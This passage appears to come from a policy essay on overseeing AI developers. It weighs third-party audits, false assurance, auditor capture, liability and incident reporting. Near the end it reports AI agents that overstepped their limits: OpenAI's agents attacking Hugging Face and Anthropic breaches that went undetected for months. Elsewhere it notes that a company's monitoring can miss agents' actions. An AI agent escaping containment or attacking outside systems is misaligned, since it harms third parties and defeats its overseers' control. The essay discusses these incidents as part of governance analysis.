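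Ziosi argues that the lack of settled knowledge is a reason to start gathering evidence, and that laws like SB 53 should produce information about risks that later rules can use. This is a good argument for disclosure and testing, but a weaker one for allowing a dangerous activity in the meantime, since some of the evidence could come from an accident.

### False assurance

An audit can also do harm by making people less careful. Suppose 10 of 100 plants have inadequate barriers, and every plant works under a limit on material that halves the harm from an escape. An audit finds 5 of the 10 bad barriers, and the regulator closes those plants. If it then lifts the limit for the 95 that passed, an escape through any of the 5 remaining bad barriers does twice as much harm as before. The total harm is the same as without the audit, but the public believes the plants are safer.

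Opponents of certificates can point to the Nimrod review, which found that audits had examined process rather than substance. An AI company could similarly pass an audit of its paperwork while its monitoring missed most of its agents' actions. The company could then truthfully say it had been independently audited, and few customers would ask what the auditor had examined.

Supporters reply that a company without an audit also reassures the public, but with only its own word. The remedy is for the auditor's conclusion to name the model version and the conditions tested, and to lapse when either changes. The British committee's proposal for a new assessment after any material change would help, as would the Code's rule that developers state when their justification would stop holding. The Code likewise states that adherence to it is not conclusive evidence that a developer has complied with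 the AI Act.

This reply works only if the people who use the certificate read it. In the example, the audit worked, but the regulator undid the benefit of closing five bad plants by dropping a safeguard, the limit on material. The regulator could have kept that limit and gained the full benefit of the closures.

### Capture of the auditor

An auditor that depends on a developer for access or income may become reluctant to criticise it. The Code lets developers appoint their own evaluators, just as the plants in Gujarat appointed their own auditors before the experiment. The rules for the Commission's own evaluations are stricter. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to consider any contract between an expert and any provider over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared ownership, management, staff or resources. If the Commission considered Accenture for an evaluation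 of Claude, Accenture's other business with Anthropic would therefore count against the firm but would not automatically rule it out.

The regulation's article on the Commission's own experts requires them to be independent only during their appointment, so an evaluator could go to work for the developer soon after finishing the report. By contrast, outside lawyers and technical experts whom a developer hires to read the Commission's files must report if they take a job with the developer or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation.

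People in this field move between research, AI companies and government. Since working on Carnegie's study, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group has gone to OpenAI. These moves don't show that the study favours anyone, and governments benefit from officials who understand the technology. A strict ban on such moves would strengthen independence but shrink an already small pool of experts.

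Developers can also influence the rules before any audit takes place. Hatheway criticised a White House plan in May to form a working group of officials and industry executives, because the companies under review would help to design the review. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own principles for AI legislation in November, which included auditing and independent evaluators. His support makes such a law more likely to pass, but it also gives legislators a reason to ask whether his preferred version would be harder on Anthropic's competitors than on Anthropic.

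Hatheway would fund a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computers and stable income. The institutes would be less financially dependent, but they would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model unless they had a legal right of access like the Commission's. The Commission could be captured too, if its officials came to rely on developers' explanations, so letting a second expert examine the evidence is still worthwhile.

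### Liability instead of prior checks

Some critics would rather make developers pay for the harm they cause than require advance approval of their decisions. A developer knows more about its model than a regulator does, and if it expects to pay for accidents, it has a reason to find the most effective precautions. It can also release a safe model without waiting for approval, and nobody has to agree on a safety test.

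This works well when the harm is moderate, a court can trace the cause, and the developer can afford the damages, but it works badly for disasters. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $200 million on a precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution would prevent five times that amount in expected harm.

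Compulsory insurance could close part of this gap, because the insurer would want evidence before it set a price. But the insurer would need someone to check the developer's figures, and it would face the same shortage of auditors and immature methods as a regulator. It would also have little history of AI disasters from which to calculate a premium.

Liability can still support prior checks. The British committee wants both, along with clear responsibility across the supply chain. If a vendor's model produced the hypothetical operator's 99% projection, the operator and vendor might today blame each other after an escape. Making the operator legally responsible for the projection would give it a stronger reason to demand the vendor's test records before using the model.

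### Incident reporting instead of prior checks

Incident reporting is cheaper, does not delay anything, and can work quickly. Anthropic found its three breaches only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records. Requiring companies to report incidents to a regulator would spread such warnings without relying on companies to publish them voluntarily.

EU rules already require serious and irreversible disruptions of critical infrastructure to be reported within two days and serious cybersecurity breaches within five, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The British committee proposes that reporting also cover near misses, which offer more lessons because they are more common than disasters. Australia's committee recommends barring regulators from using certain compulsory reports of possible unauthorised activity to impose penalties. Regulators could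 still investigate independently and penalise what they find.

Legal liability and protection for incident reports can work against each other. Liability discourages a company from reporting an incident, because the report could help someone sue. Protection encourages reporting but gives the company less reason to prevent incidents. The Australian proposal tries to preserve the incentives for both reporting and prevention by protecting the report while leaving the conduct open to punishment.

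Reporting deadlines don't help if nobody has noticed the incident. OpenAI took a week after its agents' attack on Hugging Face ended to conclude that they were probably responsible, and Anthropic's earliest breach went unnoticed for about three months. Developers have to keep records in advance because, according to the Code's recitals, information about an incident is often scattered and may be lost by the time they become aware of it. A regulator also could not calculate a containment success rate from the reports, because they give the number of escapes but not the number of challenges.

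Regulating AI at the point of use, as Narayan proposed in April, has similar strengths and limits. It suits the hypothetical plant, whose regulator understands hazardous materials and can refuse permission until it sees physical tests with large releases. It would not have helped Hugging Face, because the agents did their damage before the model had any users outside OpenAI.
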